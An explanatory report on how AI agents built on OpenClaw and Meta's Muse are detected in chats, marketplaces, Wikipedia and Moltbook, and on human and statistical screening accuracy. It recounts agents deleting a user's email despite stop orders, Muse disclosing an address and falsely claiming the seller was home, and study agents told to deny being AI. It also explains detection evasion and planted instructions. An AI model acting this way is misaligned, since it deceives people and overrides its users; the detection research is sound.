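# Screening for AI agents in human communication channels: how it is done and how far it can be trusted

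## What are AI agents doing in channels built for people?

An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, chooses actions, such as sending a message, and carries them out through tools. Agents now write in chats, email, forums, wikis, social networks and marketplace inboxes. Some are labeled as agents, some use ordinary accounts without a label, and some share an account with a real person. Screening is the attempt to establish whether a person, an agent or both are behind an account or message, and who is responsible for it.

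### From scripted bots to agents

Automated participants in conversation are older than language models. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (Wieczorek, 2026) dates the earliest kind, which applied logical rules, to the 1950s. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, was of this kind. Scripted bots still work in much the same way. A programmer decides in advance which keyword or command triggers which reply, and the bot cannot go beyond the script. A chatbot built on a language model can compose a new answer to almost any message, but it then does nothing until the user writes again.

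Canale and Soulis (2026) write in *Detecting Shadow AI* that "a chatbot answers; an agent acts." An agent can act because it runs in a loop. The model produces text, a program reads an action out of that text, a tool executes the action, and the result goes back to the model as new input. Suppose someone asks an agent to arrange a meeting. The model first outputs a request to read the calendar. The program runs the request and adds the calendar entries to the model's input. The model then outputs an email to the other participants, which the program sends and which looks to them like an ordinary email.

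In their work on detecting agents on company computers, Canale and Soulis define an agent as any software that connects to a language model (over the internet or on the same machine), runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a web browser or the file system. A commercial coding assistant and a home-made script of a few dozen lines both meet this definition, so no list of known products can cover every agent. The definition also does not require an account, a name or a visible window.

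### OpenClaw, an agent framework

Few operators, the people or organisations that run agents and answer for them, need to write the loop themselves. They install an agent framework, a program that runs the agent, connects it to channels and tools, and stores its instructions and memory. Wieczorek calls OpenClaw the most prominently covered example. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) traces it to November 2025, when the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger built a relay for WhatsApp as a weekend project. The relay grew into an assistant called ClawdBot, which was renamed Moltbot on January 27, 2026, after trademark concerns from the AI company Anthropic, and OpenClaw three days later. Within about ten weeks it could connect to 15 or more messaging platforms.

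A non-profit foundation now develops the software, which changes quickly. Version 2.0 came out on August 30, 2026. *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) reports that 933 people contributed to that version and that it contained roughly half of all the code changes the project had ever accepted.

OpenClaw's central process, the Gateway, runs continuously on the operator's own computer or server. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, it holds all the connections to messaging services, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord and Signal. One Gateway can serve all of these at once, so the same agent may be present in a family chat and a work channel.

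OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes what happens when a message arrives. The Gateway assigns the message to a session, which is a running conversation with its own history. The framework then assembles the model's input from its standing instructions, the operator's files and the conversation so far. The model requests tools and the framework runs them until there is a final reply to send and save. By default, a single attempt to answer a message may run for 48 hours. The agent answers direct requests by default, but an operator can let it stay silent in a group when nobody addresses it, so an account that never posts may still have an agent reading the messages.

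The agent's character and memory sit in ordinary text files in one folder. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* gives the purpose of each:

- AGENTS.md holds the operating instructions, which the framework loads at the start of every session.
- SOUL.md sets persona, tone and boundaries, and IDENTITY.md the agent's name and emoji.
- USER.md records the preferences, relationships and current projects of the person the agent works for.
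- A dated log collects each day's events, and MEMORY.md keeps durable facts and decisions. MEMORY.md is meant only for the private session with the owner, and not for group chats.

According to Wieczorek, the identity file also records whether the agent identifies as an AI or as something else. So an operator can change how an agent introduces itself by editing a line of text. The memory files also matter for screening, because an agent can use them to look up last week's conversation and resume it much as a person would.

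Operators extend an agent with skills, which are text files that describe how to perform a task. Weidener and colleagues counted at least 5,705 in OpenClaw's public registry in early 2026.

### The heartbeat

In every case so far, a message from somebody starts the agent's loop. The heartbeat is a timer that wakes the agent at intervals without a human prompt.

OpenClaw's documentation from July 2026 describes the original design. Every 30 minutes (every hour with some types of login), the framework sent the model a standard prompt to read and follow a checklist called HEARTBEAT.md. If nothing needed attention, the model returned a fixed acknowledgement, which the framework discarded. The sample checklist included a quick scan of the inboxes for anything urgent and, in the daytime, a brief check-in with the owner. The model's reply went to an outside channel only if the operator chose one,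 but the model could still post to a website through a tool call during the run. Operators could also limit these runs to certain hours, such as 9 a.m. to 10 p.m. in New York, so overnight activity would not necessarily reveal an agent.

By late November 2026, OpenClaw had turned the heartbeat into an ordinary scheduled job, according to its *Heartbeat migration*. First-time setup creates one job called "Proactive check", which normally runs every 30 minutes and sends its results to the owner in a direct message. The framework no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md when the job runs. Studies from early 2026 therefore describe files and settings that a current installation may lack, although the half-hourly wake-up remains. Other frameworks have adopted the idea. In Hermes, an agent from the AI company Nous Research, a timer inserts the prompt into an idle conversation as if the user had typed it, according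 to *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*.

The largest public record of heartbeats at work comes from Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, where agents post and people may only watch. It is not a channel for people, but many of the same agents also have access to their owners' chats and email. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) compares 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 40 days of activity with archived copies of the site's instruction files. An operator who installed the Moltbook skill added an instruction to the agent's heartbeat to fetch a page from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follow it. The page directed the agent to check the feed and perhaps comment or post. The server's owner could rewrite these directions at any time.

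The rewrites had visible effects. After Moltbook redesigned the page at the start of March, daily posts fell by half. Mild advice, such as a suggestion to upvote good posts, changed nothing until it became an explicit step in the checklist. This evidence is observational, and other things on the site changed during those weeks, but each of the three big shifts in activity that Zerhoudi and colleagues describe coincides with one of the six instruction changes they identified. A sudden burst of posts from many accounts may therefore come from a single change to a file that none of the accounts' owners wrote.

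### Four kinds of presence

A declared bot account is the simplest case to screen. Telegram lets operators register accounts specifically for software, and OpenClaw's documentation shows how to connect an agent to one. People in the chat can see that the account is a bot, but they may not know who runs it or whether a language model or a fixed script produces the replies.

An agent can also have its own account with no such label. Wieczorek mentions OpenClaw agents that created their own blogs, submitted code to matplotlib (a charting library for the Python programming language), and even engaged in what Wieczorek calls blackmail of software developers. Submitted code looks much the same whoever wrote it. If the account's profile and messages don't show that it belongs to an agent, the volunteers who review the code have to infer this from the contribution and the account's behavior.

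Mixed accounts, which a person and an agent share, are even harder to screen. *How to build and secure a personal AI agent with OpenClaw*, a tutorial on the programming site freeCodeCamp, connects the agent through WhatsApp's linked-devices feature, which people use to read their messages on a computer. The agent can then write from its owner's number, and contacts see the owner's usual name and picture.

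Agents also operate inside real people's email accounts. In February 2026 the AI researcher Summer Yue gave an OpenClaw agent access to her real mailbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. The mailbox was so large that the framework had to condense the conversation to fit the model's input limit, and the instruction was lost. The screenshots that Willison (2026) describes show the agent issuing commands to clear out old mail while Yue repeatedly ordered it to stop. A check on whether the account belonged to a real person would have correctly confirmed that it did, but would not have detected the agent.

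In the last kind of presence, agents use a public site for a purpose its owners never intended. Moltbook's design shows how little this takes. If an agent will fetch a page every half hour and follow its instructions, it could do the same with a page that any visitor can edit. Agents could, for example, leave instructions or results for one another on the discussion page of a neglected wiki. None of that text would be addressed to the wiki's readers, so a moderator who looked only for suspicious conversation partners would miss it.

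### Why people want to know

Employers have the most concrete reasons to look for agents. An unlisted agent may pass company data to an unknown provider, outside the company's security controls, and Canale and Soulis point out that an organisation cannot meet its legal obligations for a system it has not found. Asking staff is unlikely to produce a full list of agents. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 61% said they had avoided revealing their use of AI.

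People in a chat have reason to care whether a human is reading, because a complaint, a confidence or a plea to stop may reach only a program, as Yue's did. An agent with long-term memory may also keep what it receives. The people who run a forum or a marketplace need to know who is responsible when something goes wrong, and the number of accounts is a poor guide to how many people are behind them. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours of its launch. Weidener and colleagues report that researchers at the security company Wiz found about 17,000 human owners behind those agents, or about 88 agents per owner. One researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts.

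Researchers who study online discussion usually treat posts as evidence of what people think, and a few operators with many agents can badly distort that evidence. Wieczorek also expects agents to enter scientific publishing as ghostwriters, reviewers and authors, in numbers that could flood it.

### How to measure a screening test

Every screening method misses some agents and wrongly flags some people. For example, a platform might screen 1,000 accounts and later learn which ones were run by agents.

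| | Test result: AI | Test result: human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| People | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All accounts | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is the share of AI parties that the test labels as AI, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of human parties that the test labels as AI, here 45 of 900, or 5%. The base rate is the share of all screened parties that really are AI agents, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Unlike the other two rates, the base rate describes the population rather than the test. Outside an experiment the screener seldom knows it, although it strongly affects the share of flagged accounts that are false accusations, here 45 of 125.

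Overall accuracy, the share of correct labels, is 93.5% in this example. A test that labelled every account human would reach 90% and catch no agents, so an accuracy figure means little without the two separate rates.

Many software tests give a score instead of a yes or no, so someone has to choose the threshold above which an account counts as AI. A lower threshold catches more agents but also wrongly flags more people. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUC, the "area under the curve" that plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen agent scores higher than a randomly chosen person. If two agents score 0.9 and 0.4 and two people score 0.6 and 0.2, the agent scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that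 every agent scores higher than every person.

A test with a high AUC can still be useless in practice. A forum that will accept only one false accusation per thousand members needs to know what share of AI accounts the test catches at that threshold, and two tests with the same AUC can differ widely there. The table has no row for mixed accounts, so whoever runs the test has to either decide beforehand whether such an account counts as AI or judge each message separately.

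## What does a screening protocol assess?

A screening protocol is a fixed procedure that specifies what a screener checks about a party, what evidence the screener uses, and what follows from each result. Its designer first has to decide what they want to know, because "is it a bot?" combines at least six questions, and the answers often differ. For example, a scripted bot that posts the weather is automated, but no language model writes its words. When a person pastes a chatbot's draft into a forum, a language model wrote the words but the posting is not automated.

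| Question | Evidence that could answer it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is the account automated? | Connection records, the program that sent each message, timing | The platform; other users see only the timing |
| Did a model write the words? | The model's output logs, earlier drafts, the text itself | The AI provider and the account holder; everyone sees the text |
| Who is the operator? | Registration, payment and hosting records | The platform, the AI provider and the operator |
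| What did the operator authorise? | Instructions, permission settings, a log of approvals | The operator and the AI provider |
| What is the agent trying to achieve? | Instruction and memory files, tool calls, behavior over time | The operator and the AI provider; outsiders see only some of the behavior |
| Does its conduct break the channel's rules? | The messages, their consequences and the rules | The people affected and the moderators |

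The person at the other end of a conversation can see the text, its timing and what happens next. This is weak evidence for most of these questions, but it may be enough to judge conduct.

### The Muse case

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's new agent Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings as an experiment. Within a day, a stranger was standing outside his home. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse had agreed to a sale, given out his address for the pickup and sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from his account (Sataua, 2026, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*).

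The buyer, Usman, had come with his wife and daughter for a small used keyboard. Markus Brinsa, writing in October 2026 on the commentary site Chatbots Behaving Badly, reports that the price was 15 Canadian dollars and that Muse accepted an offer of 10. *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) describes a screenshot of Muse's summary to Robb, which includes the times. Usman arrived at about 9:15 p.m. and messaged several times. The false reply went out at 9:27, and he left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. The timeline therefore comes from the agent, and most of the other details come from Robb.

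**Was the account automated?** It was automated during these chats, but it was also Robb's real account, so it was a mixed account. Meta could confirm the automation from its own records, since it runs both Marketplace and Muse. Usman had little evidence, because the messages were written in the first person under Robb's name, and a delay of a few minutes is normal for a seller. Even a live voice would not have settled the question, because Meta has been testing human callers behind Muse, as Constantin notes.

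**Did a model write the words?** Robb chose the style when he told Muse to keep its conversations "short, casual, and human". Muse later called the message about being home "my auto-reply". A model very probably wrote it, but a simple script could have sent the same words as a stock reply. An outsider can learn almost nothing from three words, and only Meta's logs could show how the program produced them.

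**Who was the operator?** Robb set the task and received the negative rating. Meta built the agent and runs it on cloud computers, so Meta controls what the agent can do and when it has to ask. Both help run the agent, so a protocol with only one field for "operator" would leave one of them out. A moderator would need Robb to stop the messages and Meta to keep the same thing from happening to other sellers.

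**What had the operator authorised?** The accounts conflict on this point. Robb had entered his address as the pickup location, along with pickup times and payment options. When Muse asked for permission to run the listing, he chose "Allow Always" over "Allow One Time". According to Chatbots Behaving Badly, he thought this let Muse answer messages without asking each time, but he expected it to check with him before accepting an offer. When he asked why it had shared the address, Muse replied that it had treated the pickup location and his approval of automatic replies as permission, but added, "I never asked you for consent to do so."

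David Singleton of the Muse team wrote on X that when Meta investigated similar reports with users, it consistently found that Muse had followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. Robb answered that Muse did not ask him about the sale until the buyer was already there. Singleton was describing earlier cases, and the two accounts may be compatible. A log could contain a valid "Allow Always" even if Robb had never approved this price, this buyer or this use of his address. Muse's own explanation is weaker evidence than such a log, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for an earlier action even if that reason played no part in it.

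Robb later told Muse explicitly to stop sharing his address and had friends test whether it would comply. By his account, Muse shared the address again. The settings could be read as allowing the first disclosure, but not the second.

**What was the agent trying to achieve?** The agent's instructions suggest that it was trying to sell a keyboard, though to the family outside it must have looked as if a spiteful seller had haggled, invited them over and then hidden upstairs. The agent may have given the false reply to keep the sale going, or it may have produced a typical seller's answer without checking where the seller was. No public evidence shows which explanation is right, and the agent's own answer, if questioned, would be only another inference.

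It also matters whose aims an agent's behavior reflects. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026), a study of Moltbook, points out that people write the files that set an agent's persona and rules. An agent that spreads spam or manipulates others may therefore be following its operator's instructions, so harmful conduct alone is poor evidence of the agent's own intentions.

**Did its conduct break the channel's rules?** Usman could judge this as well as anyone. He had the accepted offer, the address and a message saying the seller was home, and he found the door locked. He rated the seller on that basis without knowing that software was involved, and the rating would have been just as fair if Robb had typed every word. On other channels, automation itself is against the rules. Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site, so even a flawless purchase by the agent is unwelcome there.

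### Wikipedia's bot approval

Wikipedia's volunteers have lived with automated editing for about two decades, and the English-language edition has a formal procedure for it. With minor exceptions, such as bots that edit only their operator's own pages, a bot needs approval before it runs. The bot policy lays out roughly these steps:

1. The operator opens a separate account for the bot. Its name or user page identifies it as a bot and says who runs it.
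2. The operator files a public request that describes the task, how often the bot will run, roughly how many pages it will change and whether a person will supervise it. The request also gives the programming language, says whether the code is public, and links to any discussion in which other editors supported the task.
3. Editors comment. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of experienced volunteers, can ask for changes or authorise a trial, often of around 50 edits.
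4. The operator runs the trial and links to the resulting edits, which anyone can inspect.
5. If the group approves the task, a bureaucrat, a volunteer who can grant certain account rights, adds the bot flag. Editors who watch the list of recent changes can then filter out the bot's edits.

The policy also limits how fast bots edit. The customary guideline is about one edit every ten seconds for ordinary work and one every five seconds for urgent work, which gives people some chance to notice a fault before it spreads to thousands of pages. Administrators can block a malfunctioning bot, and its operator has to answer complaints and repair the damage.

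In Wikipedia's procedure, the operator declares the automation at the start, so reviewers don't have to detect it. They assess who is responsible for the bot, what it may do and how it behaves in practice. Wikipedia doesn't require a legal name, so reviewers identify the responsible person by an account with a history on the site. That is usually enough, because the editors mainly need somebody who will respond when the bot goes wrong.

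Approval also covers a specific task, not everything the bot might do. An operator with permission to repair dead links has to file a new request before using the same bot to rewrite introductions. The dispute over Muse arose because Robb had not stated in advance whether it could accept a lower price or when it could give out his address, which he would have had to do if Marketplace had worked this way.

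The trial is the only direct test of conduct, but a short one is weak evidence that a bot is safe. Suppose a bot damages one in every hundred pages it edits, independently from page to page. The chance that it completes 50 trial edits without damage is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60%. At one edit every ten seconds, it could then make 8,640 edits a day and damage about 86 pages. Fifty clean edits rule out only error rates above roughly 6%, with 95% confidence. The public record of edits and the power to block the bot therefore matter at least as much as the trial.

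A trial is a weaker guide to the future edits of an AI agent than to those of a conventional bot, though approving a task still makes sense for both. A reviewer can work out much of what a conventional bot will do on the next page by reading its code, but the code of an agent framework gives little idea of what the model will write. The operator can also change the agent's instruction files after the trial, or the AI provider can change the model, and the account will look the same.

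Under the policy's rule on damage, an editor who makes fast, careless changes has to stop, whether the changes come from a script, a person using a script or an unaided person. This helps when nobody can establish whether an account is automated. But approval covers only operators who apply for it, so editors have to find unapproved agents on Wikimedia sites by other means.

### Moltbook's registration

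By contrast, only agents were supposed to post on Moltbook, so its registration should have verified that each new account belonged to an agent.

Moltbook's homepage, as Willison captured it at the end of January 2026, listed three steps for signing up an agent. The owner sent the agent a line telling it to read and follow the site's instruction page. The agent signed up and returned a claim link. The owner then posted on X to verify ownership. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) gives a typical wording for the post: "I'm claiming my AI agent 'AgentName' on @moltbook".

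According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the first two steps took a single request to Moltbook's server, which required no login or other credential. A person then confirmed the agent by email and with the X post. The account also had an API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request to identify its account. Descriptions differ on whether an agent had to have an owner. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link to a human operator as optional.

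The request shows that somebody or something can contact a server, the email that a person controls an inbox, and the post that a person controls an X account. The key shows that whoever sends a message has the key. The network was meant to keep people out, but the human was the only party that had to prove anything. None of the steps requires a language model. A person could send the first request from a command line, confirm the email, publish the post and then write every message on the account by hand.

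Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, which examined the site within days of its launch, found about 17,000 owners behind 1.5 million claimed agents. Wiz also found that registration had no rate limit, so anyone could register agents in a loop. People could post as "agents" with an ordinary web request, and Moltbook had no way to check whether an agent was an AI system or "just a human with a script."

Wiz concluded that the network was largely people operating fleets of bots. The ratio of agents to owners supports the part about fleets, but it is weaker evidence of what the bots were, because a fleet could consist of language-model agents, simple scripts or empty registrations. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* reports that many accounts were dormant and had never posted. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 120,811 accounts that had posted by March 9, about 8% of the 1.5 million that Moltbook had claimed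 weeks earlier. The owner count may also overstate the number of people, because an owner record ties an agent to contact details such as an email address and an X name, and one person can have several of each. The average of 88 agents per owner also doesn't show how the agents were spread, since a few owners with enormous fleets and thousands with one agent each could produce the same figure.

A more basic fault was that the code Moltbook's website sent to every visitor contained a key that gave full access to its database, including the API keys of all registered agents. Anyone could use these to post as any agent. Wiz alerted Moltbook's maintainer on the evening of January 31 (UTC). A first repair blocked access to the sensitive tables, but Wiz could still alter existing posts, and did so to demonstrate the problem. The last repair came a little over three hours after the first contact.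 Even a properly claimed account doesn't prove who wrote its posts before that repair.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that Moltbook then went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's login key. The new keys shut out anyone who had copied the old ones, but they could not show whether a model or a person was using an account, so Li estimated this from the timing of posts. Among accounts with enough posts to classify, only 15% fell in the autonomous range.

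### Moltbook's later checks

Moltbook was also flooded with spam on the day Wiz made contact. 10a Labs traced 7,179 posts to two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, and thinks a single operator probably controlled both. In the worst minute, 4,999 posts appeared. People could tell this was abuse without knowing whether a model wrote the posts.

In the same study, 10a Labs sorted 228,684 posts by content and labeled about 1.5% as malicious, for example because they asked other agents for passwords or urged them to install harmful software. The researchers state that these findings hold whether a post came from an autonomous agent or from a person operating through one. The labels describe the risk in the text, and the researchers do not present them as verified intent.

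On February 8, Moltbook limited new accounts to three posts, 20 comments and one new community in their first 24 hours. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared accounts from before and after the change. Average first-day actions fell from about 33 to 4, almost entirely because new accounts commented less. Average posts per new account fell only from 3.8 to 3.6, which is still above three, so the post limit can't have held for every account as stated. The new limits were still the most effective of the early measures, and they didn't require Moltbook to determine who or what was behind an account.

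Moltbook also introduced a puzzle that an account had to solve before its posts became visible. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes the directions its researchers gave their agents for solving it. The puzzle is a short arithmetic word problem with stray symbols scattered through the text. The agent strips out the symbols, finds two numbers and an operation, and submits the answer to two decimal places within five minutes. Ten failures lead to suspension.

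A language model can solve the puzzle in seconds, but most adults can solve it in five minutes. A person can also give it to a chatbot and continue posting through a script. 10a Labs found that people could pass the check either by hand or with a model. The check may deter the simplest scripts, which is useful against spam, but a correct answer does not distinguish agents from people.

10a Labs date the first check to early February, while Zerhoudi and colleagues say the puzzle was added to the site's instructions on February 25. In the week after February 25, daily posts rose from about 12,000 to 32,000, and the share that Moltbook flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. The puzzle clearly didn't prevent these increases, but it may not have caused any of them, because Moltbook loosened its rules on following other accounts at the same time. Two-thirds of that week's posts had the status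 "pending", up from 29%, and only 28% counted as verified.

The check also wrongly rejected an AI agent. An account called eudaemon_0 wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days, and *Autoreflection* (2026) reports that 19% of the gaps between them lasted less than a second. Some pairs of comments, each more than 500 characters long, arrived within thousandths of a second of each other, too fast for a person to have typed them. Moltbook temporarily suspended the account because it had failed the challenge meant to prove that it was an AI, and later reinstated it as verified. According to *Autoreflection*, a security design that eudaemon_0 had described in its posts would leave an agent unable to answer a challenge that arrives through the platform's content. An agent that follows any instruction in that content could answer the challenge, but it would also be the easiest kind to hijack with a malicious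 post.

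## Can people tell that they are talking to an AI agent?

In a short text chat, most people cannot reliably tell an AI agent from a person if the agent has instructions to write casually. People who work with AI-written text every day do far better, but researchers have tested them on whole articles, which give a reader many more clues than a few chat messages.

### Undisclosed teammates

Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, placed AI agents in online work groups. They recruited adults through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research, and analysed 786 participants in 471 groups. Each group had three people, two people and one agent, or one person and two agents. Everyone had a neutral name such as Kevin or Bob. Participants knew that they would work with others online, but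 not that some of the others might be AI systems.

The groups talked by text for ten minutes. Some ranked twelve objects from a plane wreck by how much they would help the survivors in a northern winter. Others decided whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, and the rest made up the plot of a film about a very capable AI.

The agents had instructions to keep messages under about 20 words, write informally, make occasional spelling mistakes and deny being an AI if anyone asked. Half the instructions called for a supportive teammate and half for a contrarian one. Each agent checked the chat roughly every 25 seconds and posted about half the time, so its messages came at irregular intervals.

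Afterwards each participant labelled both teammates, which gave 1,572 judgments.

| | Labelled AI | Labelled human | Not sure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents | 217 | 358 | 110 | 685 |
| People | 245 | 495 | 147 | 887 |

Participants accused their human teammates of being AI almost as often as they accused the agents. The hit rate was 31.7% (217 of 685), and the false alarm rate was 27.6% (245 of 887).

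### What d′ measures

Yan and colleagues summarise the two rates in a single number from signal detection theory, d′ ("d-prime"). The theory assumes that each teammate seems more or less like an AI to the judge, and that these impressions form one bell curve for agents and another for people. The judge says "AI" when the impression passes some threshold. d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations.

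The two rates are enough to calculate d′. In a normal distribution, if 31.7% of agents and 27.6% of people pass the threshold, it lies 0.477 standard deviations above the average agent and 0.594 above the average person. The average agent is therefore closer to the threshold by d′ = 0.594 − 0.477 = 0.117 standard deviations.

The subtraction keeps a judge's readiness to say "AI" from being counted as an ability to tell agents and people apart. A more suspicious judge has more hits but also more false alarms, so d′ can stay the same. These rates count "not sure" as not saying "AI", but excluding those answers changes d′ only slightly, to about 0.12.

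A d′ of zero means that the two curves coincide. At 0.117 they overlap almost completely, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.007 to 0.257, so the result is compatible with guessing, and even the top of the range would mean an AUC of only 0.57. If judges like these screened 1,000 accounts, 100 of them run by agents, they would flag about 280. Of those, 32 (11%) would be run by agents, compared with 10% if the accounts were picked at random.

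Neither the kind of task nor the agent's manner made a reliable difference. Participants did rate the agents as slightly less human than the people, at 5.10 against 5.40 on a seven-point scale. They may have noticed something, but too little to affect the labels much.

Yan and colleagues also calculated d′ for each participant. The scores averaged about zero, from which the researchers conclude that people were uniformly poor at the task. This is weak evidence, because each score rests on only two judgments. For a participant with one AI teammate and one human teammate, d′ can only be 1.35, 0 or −1.35, so an expert and a lucky guesser would both score 1.35. A participant with two AI teammates has no false alarm rate to compare with the hit rate. The same problem weakens the finding that participants who knew more about AI did no better.

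The overall rates put a rough limit on how many participants could have been experts. If 4% had been perfect judges and everyone else had guessed, the hit rate would have exceeded the false alarm rate by four percentage points, which is the gap in the table. Allowing for sampling error, the share of perfect judges could have been as high as about 9%.

### The cues people used

Participants also explained their labels in a few words. Most described a general impression that the teammate seemed human or wrote fluently. Words such as "fast", "repeating", "script" and "disagree" were typical of wrong answers and of accusations that a teammate was an AI.

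Yan and colleagues then measured features of the chat messages and checked which were associated with the label "AI" and which with actually being an AI. The last column covers groups of two people and one agent, so each person had both a human and an AI teammate in the same conversation.

| Feature of a teammate's messages | Effect on participants' labels | What it indicated in mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
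| More conversational wording | Fewer said "AI" | An agent, strongly |
| Slower replies | Fewer said "AI" | Nothing reliable |
| More positive tone | No reliable effect | An agent |
| More varied vocabulary | No reliable effect | An agent |
| Fewer function words ("the", "of", "it") | No reliable effect | An agent |

Participants took a chatty style as a sign of a person, but it was one of the best signs of an agent. This is probably because the agents were instructed to use casual language in at least 90% of messages, while people focused on ranking survival gear may not bother to be chatty. Reply speed didn't help participants either. Across all the groups, the agents replied more slowly than the people.

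### The classifier in the same study

The messages contained enough information to identify the agents. Yan and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on ten measurements, including those in the table, and tested it on groups it had not been trained on. The AUC was 0.983, which corresponds to a d′ of about 3. When the model was used to pick the most likely agent in each of 149 mixed groups, it was right 95.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. It did just as well without any information about timing.

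The test groups contained new people but the same agents, with the same two personas and style rules. The result therefore shows that these agents wrote differently from these people, but not that the model would detect an agent with other instructions. An operator who read the paper could tell an agent to be less chatty. The 95.3% also depends on knowing that exactly one member of each group is an agent, which a forum moderator doesn't know.

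The comparison with people is also uneven. The classifier learned from labelled examples, whereas the participants had none and didn't know during the chat that there was anything to look for. A fairer comparison would let people study labelled conversations first.

### When people know that one party is an AI

People need more than suspicion to tell whether they are talking to an AI agent. In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time and has to decide which is the person. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran 1,023 of these tests, each lasting up to five minutes, with 126 students and 158 Prolific workers.

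The results depended heavily on the models' instructions. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture, judges chose it as the human in 73% of games. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same persona, in 56%. Without the persona, they chose GPT-4.5 in 36% of games and LLaMa in 38%. They chose ELIZA, a scripted program from the 1960s, in 23%.

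Judges picked the real person over GPT-4.5 with its persona in only 27% of games. If they couldn't see any difference, they would have picked the real person about half the time, so they must have noticed a difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The persona that produced this effect was just text, like the persona file of an OpenClaw agent.

Jones and Bergen also ran a version with 205 new participants in which every game lasted 15 minutes. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that judges chose the newer GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. The extra time helped the judges little against the language models.

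Shared background may help. The students did better than the Prolific workers, including against LLaMa with its persona, where they picked the real person in 55% of games compared with 35%. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* suggests that this may be because the students could ask each other about campus life. But the Prolific workers came from a different population, and the students seemed to do better whatever they asked about.

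In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested whether Finnish judges could spot ChatGPT 5.2. They expected the judges to succeed, because models see much less Finnish than English in training and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. The 36 judges had no time limit, and games took between 30 and 100 minutes. Of the judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

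The clues that judges favoured misled them. For example, judges mentioned colloquial Finnish in 23 rounds, always taking it as a sign of a person, and were right in only two. They did better when they relied on what they knew about the technical limits of language models, but they used that knowledge in only 24 of 178 rounds.

ChatGPT wrote its own instructions for the Finnish game after the researchers described the experiment to it. In UC San Diego's article, Bergen suggests that models may be better at appearing human than at working out what that takes. The Finnish result is some evidence that a newer model can do both. But the program told ChatGPT how long the human's answer was, which removed one possible clue. With only 33 firm answers, the judges' true accuracy could be from about 35% to 68%. Segersven and Henttonen counted the model as passing if the judges did not do significantly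 better than chance, a standard that is easier to meet in a small experiment.

People have done somewhat better in other settings. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot. Players were right in 68% of games overall but in only 60% of games against a bot, so a forum that relied on players like these would miss four bots in ten. In the paper's own experiment, 17 people and 19 language models talked in group chats, and some people still mistook models for humans.

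### Practised readers

The strongest evidence that people can detect AI writing comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). Paid readers judged whether each of 300 English non-fiction articles, all under 1,000 words, was written by a person or by AI. Half came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and a language model wrote the other half to match them in title, topic and length.

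Four readers who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI. They also labelled slightly more than half of the human articles as AI, so their d′ was about 0.1, nearly the same as in Yan and colleagues' chat experiment, but they were confident in their answers. Five readers who often used language models for writing or editing labelled 93% of the same AI articles and about 4% of the same human articles as AI. Their d′ was about 3.2, similar to the chat classifier's.

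A majority vote of the five experts was wrong about only one of the 300 articles. Paraphrasing the AI articles didn't fool them, nor did a prompt designed to make the text look human. The experts looked for words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and for formulaic structure and vague, optimistic endings. Only one of the automatic detectors in the study, the commercial product Pangram, came close to their result.

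Individual experts were less reliable than the group. One caught between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in the first three rounds, but only 17% when OpenAI's o1-pro model wrote them, and none when the model was also instructed to write like a human. This reader had relied too much on informal language as a sign of a human writer, as the Finnish judges did.

The experts' majority vote never labelled a human-written article as AI, but with 150 human articles the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 2%. Those articles were also written by professional journalists. False accusations might be much more common on a forum, where members include people who write in a hurry, write in a second language or have picked up words that chatbots often use.

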